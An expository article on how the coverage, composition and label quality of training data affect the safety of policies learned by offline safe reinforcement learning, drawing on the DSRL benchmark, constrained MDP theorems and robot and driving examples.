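# How Training Data Affects the Safety of Controllers Learned by Reinforcement Learning

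## Background: learning a safe controller from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act from numerical feedback on the results of its actions. It learns a policy, also called a controller, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes next. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second feedback signal for unsafe events such as collisions. The goal is a policy that does its task well while keeping those events rare or absent.

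In many settings, such as driving and medicine, engineers cannot let a half-trained policy practise in the real world because it would cause accidents. They instead train it on recordings of human operators, older controllers or simulations. Apart from any assumptions the engineers build in, these recordings are the learning algorithm's only evidence of what is dangerous, so their content greatly affects how safe the resulting policy is.

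### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of simulated robot tasks, and one of the simplest makes a good running example. A small robot named Point moves on a flat floor and must drive to a goal. Each time it arrives, the simulator puts a new goal somewhere else. Eight hazard areas are scattered at random on the floor. The robot can drive through them, but the simulator penalizes it for doing so.

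A **state** describes the situation at one time step. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 2,022 runs of this task for *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and each state in their data is a list of 60 numbers. The robot senses the goal and the hazards with a coarse, lidar-like sensor (*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, 2022). An **action** is a pair of numbers, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the range of each number as −1 to 1.

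After every action, the simulator returns two more numbers. The **reward** is a small amount for getting closer to the goal, plus a larger bonus for reaching it. The **cost** is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 if it isn't, so the total cost of a run is the number of steps spent in hazards. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that such a single on-off signal was the default in Safety Gym, the OpenAI suite that Safety-Gymnasium descends from. The measure is crude because a step at the edge of a hazard adds the same cost as a step at its centre.

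A **trajectory** records the states, actions, rewards and costs of one whole run, here up to 1,000 steps. Hazards often lie on the straight line to the goal, so a robot that cuts across them collects reward faster than one that drives around them.

### The objective, and what it permits

The standard way to write down this trade-off is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a distribution of starting states. For a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps, let $R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ be the total reward and $C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$ the total cost. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected values of these two totals under a policy $\pi$, that is, their averages over all the runs that the policy might produce. With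 a cost budget $\kappa$, the task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{while keeping}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\kappa .$$

Ji and colleagues use a close variant with several cost functions, each with its own budget, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that cost determines which policies are feasible and reward ranks those policies.

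The constraint limits the average cost across runs, so individual runs can still exceed the budget. Suppose the budget for the Point robot is 20, and a policy stays out of the hazards in nine runs out of ten but spends 100 steps inside them in the tenth. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it satisfies the CMDP even though one run in ten has a cost of five times the budget. A policy that enters hazards on every run can also satisfy the constraint, for example by spending exactly 15 steps in them each time.

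*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same criticism of expected-cost limits and instead requires an expected cost of exactly zero. Because costs are never negative, they can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. This hard constraint is far stricter than a small budget. For example, suppose a policy enters a hazard with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, independently, and leaves again at once. Its expected cost is 1, well within a budget of 20, but the chance of at least one violation in a run is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

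Whether a designer wants a budget or a hard constraint depends on what the cost represents. A budget is reasonable for gearbox wear or time over a speed limit, but not for collisions with pedestrians. However, a hard constraint is impossible to satisfy from some states. For example, a vehicle heading for an obstacle too fast to stop has not yet incurred any cost, but every action available to it leads to a violation. Wang and Zhang therefore try to learn the set of states from which a system can still avoid violations indefinitely.

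### Learning with and without new experience

In **online** learning, the policy repeatedly acts, observes the reward and cost, and updates. A common method penalizes cost, raising the penalty while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowering it while the policy is under the limit. This method relies on letting the policy make mistakes, which is harmless in a simulator. Liu and colleagues point to driving as a case where mistakes are not harmless, since trying unknown actions on real roads is unacceptable.

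**Offline** learning trains only on a fixed dataset. The data come from a behaviour policy, which may be a person, an old controller or a mixture of many, and it is often unclear which. If the recordings don't show whether a gap between two hazards is wide enough, an online learner can try driving through it, but an offline learner has to guess or keep to what the recordings show.

The plainest offline method is **behaviour cloning**, which treats control as a prediction problem: given the recorded state, predict the recorded action. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and with the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, training minimises

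$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the data. Neither reward nor cost appears in this expression. A clone of reckless driving is a reckless driver. The obvious remedy is to throw out the trajectories that exceed the budget before training, and Liu and colleagues include both versions among their baselines, under the names BC-All and BC-Safe.

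Other methods try to work out the consequences of an action, and for this they need **value functions**. The cost value function of a policy is the cost to expect from now on:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

A reward value function has the same form with $r$ in place of $c$. A cost value function can flag a bad action well before the robot touches a hazard. Training usually proceeds one step at a time. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ with cost $c$, the algorithm moves its estimate for $(s,a)$ towards $c$ plus $\gamma$ times its current estimate for $s'$. These updates carry information about a hazard backwards through the data, from the step where the cost occurred to the steps that led there, and they carry errors backwards in the same way.

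Two features of these estimates matter for safety. First, the discount factor gives less weight to later violations. At $\gamma=0.95$, the value Wang and Zhang use for their own cost estimate, a violation ten steps ahead counts for 0.60 as much as an immediate one, and a violation a hundred steps ahead for about 0.006. Second, a value function always describes a particular policy. If it describes the behaviour policy, a low estimate means that the action, followed by what the people or programs in the recordings did next, tended not to lead to violations. It doesn't show that the action is safe under a new policy that does something else next.

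### Why a learned policy meets new states

Recorded data is less reliable for control than for most kinds of prediction because a controller's action influences the next state, whereas an image classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image. How often a policy visits each state depends on the policy itself, so replacing the behaviour policy with a learned one changes the inputs, a mismatch called **distribution shift**.

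For example, every recorded run of the Point robot might pass a certain hazard at a comfortable distance. The clone imitates these runs well but turns slightly late, which brings it closer to the hazard than any run in the data. It has no training examples there, so it extrapolates, and its next action is likely to be worse than the last. The dataset also contains no recovery for the clone to copy, so the robot can end up inside the hazard even though no single prediction was far off.

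Value-based methods run into the same problem in a different way. They search for actions with a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost, and this search tends to find actions whose estimates are wrong, because the dataset contains nothing to correct them. In online learning, trying such an action once would reveal the error. Su and colleagues name distribution shift and limited coverage as the main difficulties of the offline setting, and theorists measure the mismatch with a ratio called the concentrability coefficient.

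### DSRL, the common test bed

Researchers can compare methods only if they train them on the same recordings. General offline reinforcement learning had a shared collection, D4RL, but its datasets include no explicit safety constraints. Liu and colleagues therefore built Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which keeps D4RL's format and adds a cost to every step. It covers 38 tasks in three simulators.

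| Simulator | Tasks | What incurs cost | Maximum steps per run | Trajectories | Cost budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | hazards, obstacles, wrong buttons, leaving the permitted area | 500 or 1,000 | 40,310 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | exceeding a speed limit | 1,000 | 11,399 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | leaving a safe region, excessive speed | 100 to 500 | 15,384 | 10, 20, 40 |
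| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | collisions, leaving the road, speeding | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

The Bullet-Safety-Gym count is the sum of the figures for each task. The overview in the same publication gives 14,498, which is lower by 886, exactly the size of the BallCircle dataset, so the overview probably left that dataset out.

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained policies with seven online safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost budget, and kept the trajectories. Runs are cautious under a tight budget and become fast and high-cost under a loose one. The team then merged all the trajectories and plotted each one by total reward and total cost. A density filter deleted some trajectories where the points were crowded. The driving data come instead from a rule-based driver model, which the team set to varying degrees of aggressiveness.

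This procedure gives DSRL a wide spread of outcomes, which suits a benchmark. But curation determines the proportions of safe and unsafe runs, and a log from a working factory or a fleet of cars would look quite different. The density filter also uses only each run's total reward and cost. Two runs with the same totals may have taken different routes across the floor, so deleting one can remove states that no other run visits. Liu and colleagues concede that some discarded trajectories may not have been redundant.

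Scoring uses two normalised numbers. If $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the average total reward and cost of the policy in test runs, then

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

The constants $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for the task. They stay fixed when a researcher removes part of the data, so scores remain comparable. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the budget is 0, and is 0 otherwise. A policy with an average cost of 15 under a budget of 20 has a normalised cost of 0.75, and a normalised cost of up to 1 is within budget.

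The earlier preprint, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), uses slightly different formulas. It multiplies the normalised reward by 100, although its results tables leave out this factor, and it keeps $\epsilon$ positive throughout. The tasks, the collection procedure and the budgets are the same in both versions. The preprint's main results table covers only 23 of the 38 tasks, with the rest in an appendix, so its averages don't match those of the published table.

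A normalised cost below 1 does not guarantee that a policy meets every budget, because the published figures average over three budgets, three random seeds and 20 test runs for each combination, 180 runs in all. A policy with an average cost of 30 at every budget would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against budgets of 20, 40 and 80. Its mean score of 0.875 would count as safe, although the policy exceeds the strictest budget by 50%. Like every expected-cost limit, the score also doesn't show how bad the worst run was. Liu and colleagues tuned the settings of their baselines by running policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user could not do.

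DSRL is still widely used. Su and colleagues test on all 38 tasks, Wang and Zhang test on 17, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it for all its experiments. However, cost budgets vary between papers. Wang and Zhang set a budget of 10 for every task, so a normalised cost of 0.5 in their results means a lower actual cost than the same figure under a budget of 40.

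### Coverage, composition and label quality

"Good data" can mean at least three things, and a dataset may have one without the others.

**Coverage** is how well the data represent the states and actions that the learned policy will encounter. It depends little on how skilled the recorded behaviour is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes expert datasets as high in quality but narrow, and random ones as broad but poor in reward. For example, two thousand flawless runs that all pass the hazards on the left contain no data about passing them on the right.

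**Composition** is the mix of safe and unsafe, high-reward and low-reward trajectories in a dataset. Researchers can vary it deliberately. *DexDICE* (2026), for example, builds datasets for each combination of safe or unsafe behaviour and high or medium return. It produces the high-return datasets with two algorithms, one that keeps to the cost limit and one that ignores it.

**Label quality** is whether the costs were recorded and are correct. A simulator can compute the exact cost of each step automatically. Outside a simulator, a person has to judge what was dangerous and may have time to label only a few trajectories. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) studies this situation with 50 to 400 labeled trajectories.

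DSRL includes filters that alter its datasets in roughly these ways. One thins out the trajectories, which indirectly affects coverage. Another changes the composition by removing trajectories from a chosen region of the reward-cost plot, such as the safe ones with high reward. A third corrupts the labels by rewriting the totals of a percentage of high-cost trajectories so that they look safe and successful.

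Outside such controlled experiments, the three properties are hard to separate. Deleting every unsafe run from the Point robot's data changes its composition, but it also reduces coverage, because only those runs contained data from inside a hazard. If the cost labels are wrong, the deletion removes the wrong runs.

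## How gaps in the data lead to unsafe actions

Suppose two hazards lie between the Point robot and its goal, with a narrow passage between the hazards, and every recorded run goes around both. The dataset then contains many turns at this spot but no example of driving straight on. An algorithm that learns from these runs can still produce a policy that drives straight into the passage.

### From a missing action to an unfamiliar state

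The problem starts with the cost value function, usually a neural network, which returns an estimate for any state and action, even if the pair never occurs in the data. Its estimate for driving straight on depends on how the network generalises from the recorded turns. Those turns led around the hazards and incurred zero cost, so the estimate for driving straight on may well be close to zero too. Researchers call this mistake **extrapolation error**.

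Next, the algorithm picks the action with the best estimates. Driving straight on is the shortest way to the goal, so the algorithm estimates that it will bring high reward and low cost. The recorded runs contain no data that would correct this mistake.

The backward updates also spread the error to earlier steps, because many algorithms value the next state by its most promising action. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes this effect for a hazard value, which measures the worst violation still ahead if the robot acts as well as possible. Computing it involves taking a minimum over actions, and the result is too low if that minimum includes actions outside the dataset. In the example, the states before the passage begin to look safe because they lead to a route that appears safe.

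When the policy runs, the robot enters the passage and has a hazard close by on each side, a situation that never appears in the data. Only one action was unfamiliar before the robot entered, but inside the passage every action is, so the policy relies on guesses until the robot gets out. A behaviour clone drifts into new states through small mistakes, whereas an algorithm that searches its own estimates for the best action can choose actions that lead directly to such states.

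Longer runs leave more time for such errors to build up. DSRL contains "Circle" tasks from two simulators with almost identical rules. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which relies on a cost value function, had a normalised cost of 0.33 for a car in the 300-step version and 2.29 in the easier of the two 500-step versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer runs and shorter simulation steps explain the difference. The versions compared here also differ in their datasets and budgets, so this is weak evidence for the effect of run length alone.

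### Why the search favours underestimated costs

The network's overestimates and underestimates of cost don't balance out, because the algorithm searches for actions with low estimates, and an action can have a low estimate simply because the network underestimates its cost.

Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and each estimate of that cost has an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is on average about 1.5 units below the true cost. It is too low unless all ten errors are positive, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The average shortfall grows to about 2.5 units with 100 actions and about 3.2 with 1,000.

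A cost limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose all ten actions are unsafe, each with a true cost one unit above the limit. The chance that at least one appears to be within the limit is $1-0.841^{10}$, or about 82%. An algorithm that discards actions with estimated costs above the limit and then maximises reward would therefore usually choose an unsafe action.

The search also tends to choose actions that fall in gaps in the data, because the errors are largest there. Suppose nine of the ten actions are common in the data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the tenth is absent and has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If all true costs are equal, the absent action has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time, and in those cases its estimate is about 0.9 units too low on average. Even if its true cost is one unit higher than the others', it still has the lowest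 estimate about one time in eight.

These figures assume independent errors. A network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, which weakens the effect. If every pair of the ten unit-size errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average shortfall drops from 1.5 to about 1.1. If all ten errors are identical, the search has no effect on the average error, although the estimates can still be wrong.

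However, the backward updates can add up the shortfalls from many steps. For example, a long chain of states might have ten equally costly actions and fresh independent errors in each state, with a discount factor of 0.95. One step back, the update passes on a bias of 0.95 × 1.54, or about 1.5 units. Two steps back, the bias is 0.95 × (1.46 + 1.54), or about 2.9, and far back it approaches 29. Real errors are rarely so independent, but the example shows how a modest error at each step can make a long-term estimate very misleading.

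Most algorithms weigh cost against reward instead of minimising cost alone, so the search tends to select actions whose cost is underestimated and whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the two are weighted equally and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one unit. If ten actions have the same true cost and reward, the selected action's cost estimate is on average about 1.1 units too low and its reward estimate about 1.1 units too high.

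Liu and colleagues argue that small biases rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning but become important when there is a cost limit. Underestimating the cost leads to almost no penalty and a risky policy, while overestimating it leads to an overly cautious one. CPQ had both kinds of result in their benchmark. Its normalised cost was 9.66 and 12.51 on two tasks in which a car must press buttons. In the driving simulator, its average cost was only 0.06, but its average normalised reward was −0.06, which is below the worst total on record. These results fit their explanation, although final scores don't show how large the estimation errors were.

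### The concentrability coefficient

How large these errors can get depends on how well the data match the policy. To measure the match, theorists first describe where a policy spends its time. The occupancy $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time steps at which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,P^{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

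Let $\mu_D(s,a)$ be the probability of the same pair in the distribution that produced the data. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the **concentrability coefficient** of the policy as

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if the data match the policy's behaviour exactly, and larger otherwise. It is infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that the data distribution never produces.

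Suppose a target policy spends 2% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200, so the coefficient is at least 200. A dataset of 10,000 independent samples contains one example of the pair on average, and the chance that it contains none is $(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 samples. Ignoring the discount, 2% of a 1,000-step run is 20 steps. If each step incurs a cost of 1, this pair alone uses up a budget of 20, and more than a third of 10,000-sample datasets would not contain it.

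Real recordings are less informative than independent samples. DSRL's 2,022 runs of the Point robot contain up to about two million steps, so a state-action pair that makes up 0.01% of them would occur up to about 200 times. But those could all come from two or three runs in which the robot lingered in one place.

The coefficient also doesn't measure danger. A rarely recorded patch of empty floor raises it as much as a rarely recorded hazard. Engineers can't calculate it from a dataset alone, because it depends on the occupancy of a policy that nobody has run yet, so they need practical substitutes.

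### Covering every policy or one good policy

Early theorems required data that cover every possible policy. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, trace the first coefficient for measuring this coverage to work by Munos in 2003. The coefficient is the probability of moving to a state divided by that state's share of the data, maximized over all states and actions. The ratio is lower when transitions are random, because the probability is spread over many next states. In a deterministic system with 1,000 reachable states, the coefficient is at least 1,000 for any dataset, because some state must make up 0.1% of the data or less. Later versions consider the states that any sequence of policies could reach after a given number of steps. Santos and colleagues note that these coefficients are hard to interpret and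 give little guidance on what data to collect.

Requiring the data to cover every policy is especially awkward for safety, because the recordings would have to include every way of driving into a hazard. The main reason for learning offline is to avoid that kind of experience.

More recent theorems assume only **partial coverage**. The data must then include the state-action pairs of a single target policy, normally an optimal one, instead of those of all policies, as uniform coverage requires (Hong and Tewari, 2024, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*). This is much easier to satisfy. If a good policy produced 5% of the data, its coefficient is at most 1 / 0.05 = 20, whatever the other 95% contains.

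The size of the coefficient determines how much data a theorem requires. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys such results and describes the data requirement in most of them as a product of factors for coverage, the complexity of the problem, the length of a run and the desired accuracy. He presents this product as a reading aid, not a theorem. In his account, poor coverage raises the data requirement even for a simple problem, and if the coefficient is infinite, nobody can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.

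### What theorems on constrained learning guarantee

Under several assumptions, Ko and colleagues prove one of the stronger results for learning with constraints when the data has only partial coverage. They write each constraint as an extra reward that must stay above a threshold. For example, a limit of 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 can be written as a reward of 1 for each safe step and 0 for each unsafe one, which must average at least 0.98.

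- The data are independent samples, and the learner knows an upper bound $C^{*}$ on the coefficient of an optimal policy.
- Some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin to spare.
- The set of candidate policies includes an optimal one, and the set of candidate weights includes the ratio between its occupancy and the data distribution.
- The set of candidate value functions is rich enough to represent the reward and constraint values of every candidate policy, in certain combinations.

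With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy then falls short of the optimal reward by at most $\varepsilon_n$, and misses each threshold by at most the same amount, where

$$\varepsilon_n=\tilde{O}\!\left(C^{*}\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(I\,|\mathcal{W}|\,|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta\big)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $I$ is the number of constraints, and $|\mathcal{W}|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{Q}|$ are the numbers of candidate weights, policies and value functions. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error bound takes four times as much data. If the coefficient $C^{*}$ doubles, keeping the same bound also takes four times as much data, because $C^{*}$ is outside the square root. A dataset with a coefficient of 200 would need 10,000 times as many samples as one with a coefficient of 2. Since this is an upper bound, a better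 algorithm might need fewer samples, or a sharper proof might show that fewer are enough.

The theorem guarantees only that the policy nearly satisfies the constraint, so its cost may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon_n$. The cost and the limit are both averages per step, so an error of 0.01 amounts to about 10 extra steps in hazards over 1,000 steps, or half of a budget of 20. The theorem also requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with room to spare, which excludes the hard constraint from the previous section. No policy can have a cost below zero, so a designer who wants zero cost would have to loosen the limit slightly for the theorem to apply.

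Ko and colleagues acknowledge that being able to represent the values of every candidate policy is a strong assumption. They need it because their method looks for a saddle point, a balance between a policy that maximises the objective and penalties for violations. They construct examples in which a poor policy forms such a balance even though the candidate sets contain the optimal one. The assumption rules out these false solutions, but it is unknown whether a weaker one would suffice. The theorem also gives no method for checking $C^{*}$ on a real dataset, and it doesn't limit how far an individual run can violate the constraints.

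An algorithm with a fragile final step can learn a poor policy even from data with good coverage. Some methods first learn weights for the recorded actions and then imitate the data with those weights. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which each state-action pair makes up a quarter of the data. With suitably chosen weights, weighted imitation picks a policy with a return of 1/14 instead of 1/2 at least a quarter of the time, however large the dataset. Their own algorithm, PDOCRL, therefore optimises the policy directly.

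The method kept its average normalised cost below 1 on all eight of DSRL's BulletSafetyGym tasks, which none of the benchmark's seven baselines achieved. However, its average reward was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for behaviour cloning trained only on safe runs. Its reward was close to zero or negative on three tasks, so part of its safety seems to come from doing very little.

The earlier result by Hong and Tewari covers linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, whereas a previous efficient method needed $1/\varepsilon^{4}$. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as much data instead of 16. The bound applies to a mixture that picks at random from all the policies produced during training, so it covers their average, and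 any one of them may be worse.

### Why covering a good policy doesn't show that another is safe

Suppose the data cover an optimal policy, which passes the hazards on the left, but contain nothing about a passage on the right. The data fit a world where the passage is free of cost just as well as one where every step in it costs 1. A policy that spends 50 steps of a 1,000-step run in the passage has a cost of 0 in the first world and 50 in the second. Collecting more recordings from the left would never show which world is the real one.

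This also matters during training, because an algorithm goes through many policies before it reaches the final one. For example, an algorithm that adjusts its penalty on cost must check whether the current policy exceeds the limit. Offline, it can only estimate this, and Ko and colleagues explain that the data may not cover the policies that arise during training. If the algorithm underestimates the cost of the passage on the right, it lowers the penalty when it should raise it, and the next policy may be less safe. Earlier methods of this kind therefore needed data that covered the intermediate policies too.

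PDOCRL avoids this by describing a candidate's behaviour as a reweighting of the recorded data, $\mu(s,a)=w(s,a)\,\mu_D(s,a)$, where no weight exceeds $C^{*}$. A state-action pair with no data has $\mu_D(s,a)=0$, so it gets no share of the candidate's behaviour. The algorithm can then estimate rewards and constraints by averaging over recorded samples. Methods that penalize unfamiliar actions have a similar aim, but they apply the penalty to the value estimates.

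Data that cover an optimal policy may still not be enough to find a good one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves this for learning without safety constraints. It assumes that the learner's candidate value functions include the optimal one and that updating any candidate by one step of lookahead yields another function the learner can represent. Under these assumptions, it constructs problems in which the data cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most 2, but learning still takes a very large number of samples.

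In their construction, the first choice leads to one of two branches. On one branch, the recorded action earns the full reward. On the other, the full reward goes to one of two actions that the data never contain. Both branches have the same optimal value, so knowing the values doesn't help the learner choose, and it must find out which first action leads to the branch with useful data. The first actions differ by only a small amount $\Delta$ in their average immediate reward, and many intermediate states hide where each one leads. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the required number of samples grows at least as fast as

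$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^{2}}\right\},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. With $\Delta=0.01$ and at least 100 million states, the second factor is 10,000. Liu, Snyder and Wei conclude that a learner can narrow down the true value function and still not know which policy is safe to deploy. "Safe" here means reliably rewarding. But an unconstrained problem is also a constrained problem whose limit never binds, so the result carries over to constrained learning under the same assumptions. It doesn't contradict the theorem by Ko and colleagues, which makes stronger assumptions about what the learner can represent.

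### Does more data lead to safer policies?

According to the theorems, errors shrink as a dataset grows, provided the new data come from a distribution with adequate coverage. In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by using DSRL's density filter to keep different percentages of the trajectories and training the benchmark's algorithms on each version. Averaged over the Safety-Gymnasium and BulletSafetyGym tasks, cost fell for most algorithms as the number of trajectories rose.

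CPQ and BCQ-Lag were especially sensitive to sparse data. BCQ-Lag combines a method for staying close to recorded actions with an adjustable penalty for safety violations. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model, was less affected. One plausible reason is that CDT predicts actions from recorded sequences instead of searching for the action with the best estimated value, so it is less likely to choose an action whose value is overestimated.

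A method that is less sensitive to thin data can still be unsafe. On the full datasets, CDT's average normalised cost was 1.06 for Safety-Gymnasium and 1.04 for BulletSafetyGym, slightly over the limit in both. BCQ-Lag averaged 3.29 and 3.11, far over the limit even with all the available data. The experiment thinned out trajectories across the whole reward-cost plot, so it is better evidence about the quantity of data than about what happens when one dangerous region is missing altogether.

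Researchers later studied similar questions about other algorithms. Su and colleagues trained their 2025 method, B2R, on random subsets of the safe trajectories, with a cost budget of 10. The table gives the normalised cost, averaged over three random seeds and 20 test runs.

| Task in Su and colleagues | 5% of safe runs | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
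| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Driving, easy road, sparse traffic | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Driving, medium road, average traffic | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On the two Circle tasks, policies trained on the smallest subset, 5% of the safe runs, incurred more than twice the permitted cost, while 20% was enough to stay within the limit. DSRL has only 886 BallCircle runs, so the smallest subset for that task contained at most 44. The driving tasks show no steady trend. On the medium road, the policy stayed within the limit with 5% of the runs but far exceeded it with 20%. Su and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which fits the Circle tasks better than the medium-road result. With so few seeds, an unlucky subset could explain the jump.

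*Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varies the number of trajectories in small, randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1, using one dataset that meets the limit and one that doesn't. Two cautious methods, one of which penalizes actions that the data covers sparsely, consistently met the limit with fewer trajectories than the less cautious methods. This suggests that the amount of data an algorithm needs depends partly on how it handles gaps in the data.

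*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a newer sequence model, RCDT, with CDT and behaviour cloning on reduced DSRL datasets. One test keeps only the trajectories with the highest and lowest rewards. As the share kept at each end fell from 30% to 10%, RCDT still had the highest reward and a cost comparable to CDT's, while behaviour cloning often had very large costs. This agrees with the 2023 finding that sequence models still perform fairly well with less data. But selecting trajectories by reward changes a dataset's composition as well as its size. Also, none of these later experiments repeats the original comparison of BCQ-Lag, CPQ and CDT on thinned data.

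## What safe and unsafe trajectories each teach a policy

Two datasets of the same size can produce very different policies if one contains more unsafe trajectories than the other. Extra unsafe trajectories can make a policy worse or better, depending on how the algorithm uses them.

Suppose one recorded run of the Point robot cuts across a hazard. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy this run, so the policy becomes more likely to drive into hazards. An algorithm with a cost value function uses the same run to update its estimates backward from the hazard, which raises the estimated cost of the actions that led there.

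Unsafe steps near a hazard's edge are more informative about where danger begins than those near its centre. If the closest safe step in the data is 40 cm from the centre and the farthest unsafe step is 10 cm from it, the edge could be anywhere in between. A run that just crosses the edge narrows that range, whereas another hundred steps near the centre add almost nothing.

Unsafe runs also contain a lot of safe driving. A 1,000-step run with a cost of 60 has 940 steps that incur no cost, and some of them may show a quick way to the goal that no cautious run takes. Deleting the whole run removes those steps as well.

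### Cloning all trajectories or only the safe ones

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of unsafe data on a cloned policy by comparing BC-All, which copies every trajectory, with BC-Safe, which copies only those within the cost budget. They used all 38 DSRL datasets and the benchmark's usual three budgets per task. A tighter budget leaves BC-Safe with fewer trajectories to train on. The table gives the published averages of the normalised scores.

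| Simulator | BC-All reward | BC-All cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Removing the unsafe trajectories cut the average cost by about three quarters. BC-All stayed within the limit on 7 of the 38 tasks, and BC-Safe on 31. The loss of reward ranged from about a fifth in Bullet-Safety-Gym to more than half in the driving simulator.

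The trade-off also varied a lot between tasks. When a four-legged robot had to run under a speed limit, the filter reduced the cost from 3.72 to 0.29 and left the reward at 0.98. For the Point robot with its eight hazards, the clone of the full dataset was already just within the limit, with a cost of 0.95. Filtering lowered its cost to 0.54 but also cut its reward by a third.

Training on safe trajectories did not always produce a safe policy. On a difficult road with sparse traffic, BC-Safe had a normalised cost of 3.25, compared with 1.80 for BC-All. Its cost also reached 3.38 on one of the car's Circle tasks. A policy cloned from safe trajectories can still drift into states that those trajectories never visited, and BC-Safe has fewer trajectories to learn from. The filter changes both the number of trajectories and their mix, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

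### Why fast, risky runs attract a learner

In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues describe trajectories with high reward and high cost as tempting but risky for offline learners. Behaviour cloning copies these trajectories because they are in the data. Algorithms that optimise for reward also favour them because their reward is high.

Suppose the Point robot's data contain shortcuts with a reward of 30 and a cost of 60, and careful runs with a reward of 20 and no cost. Many algorithms score behaviour as its reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ times its cost. With $\lambda=0.25$, a shortcut scores 30 − 15 = 15, which is lower than a careful run's 20. But if the algorithm underestimates the shortcut's cost as 30, the shortcut scores 22.5 and ranks above the careful run.

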